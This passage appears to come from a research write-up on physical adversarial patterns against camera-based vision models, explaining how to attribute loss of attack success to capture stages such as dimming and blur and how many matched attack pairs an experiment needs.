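This measures how much modelling a stage helps, which can differ from how much the stage weakens the attack. Automatic exposure might weaken a pattern considerably, yet leaving it out of the model would make little difference if the optimiser had already found the strongest pattern available. To measure the weakening itself, researchers would keep the patterns fixed and switch the stages on one at a time in the emulation.

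The loss attributed to each stage then depends on the order in which the stages are added. Suppose a set of patterns has a digital success rate of 95%. Dimming alone lowers it to 80%, blur alone lowers it to 70%, and both together lower it to 20%. Dimming accounts for 15 points of the loss if it is added first and 50 if it is added after blur. Averaging over both orders assigns 32.5 points to dimming and 42.5 to blur, which add up to the full loss of 75. With six stages there are 64 combinations to emulate, which takes computing time but no further photographs.

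Capturing attacks from the full model and six simplified ones on the same scenes and targets makes the comparison more sensitive. If including a stage in the model raises the success rate from 60% to 70%, because 15% of the attacks start to work and 5% stop working, about 150 matched pairs of attacks would be enough to detect the difference four times out of five. Two unrelated groups would need about 350 attacks each. The attacks should cover many objects, since results from a single book or stop sign cannot show which surfaces benefit. Each object also needs control captures without a pattern and with a random pattern of the same brightness.
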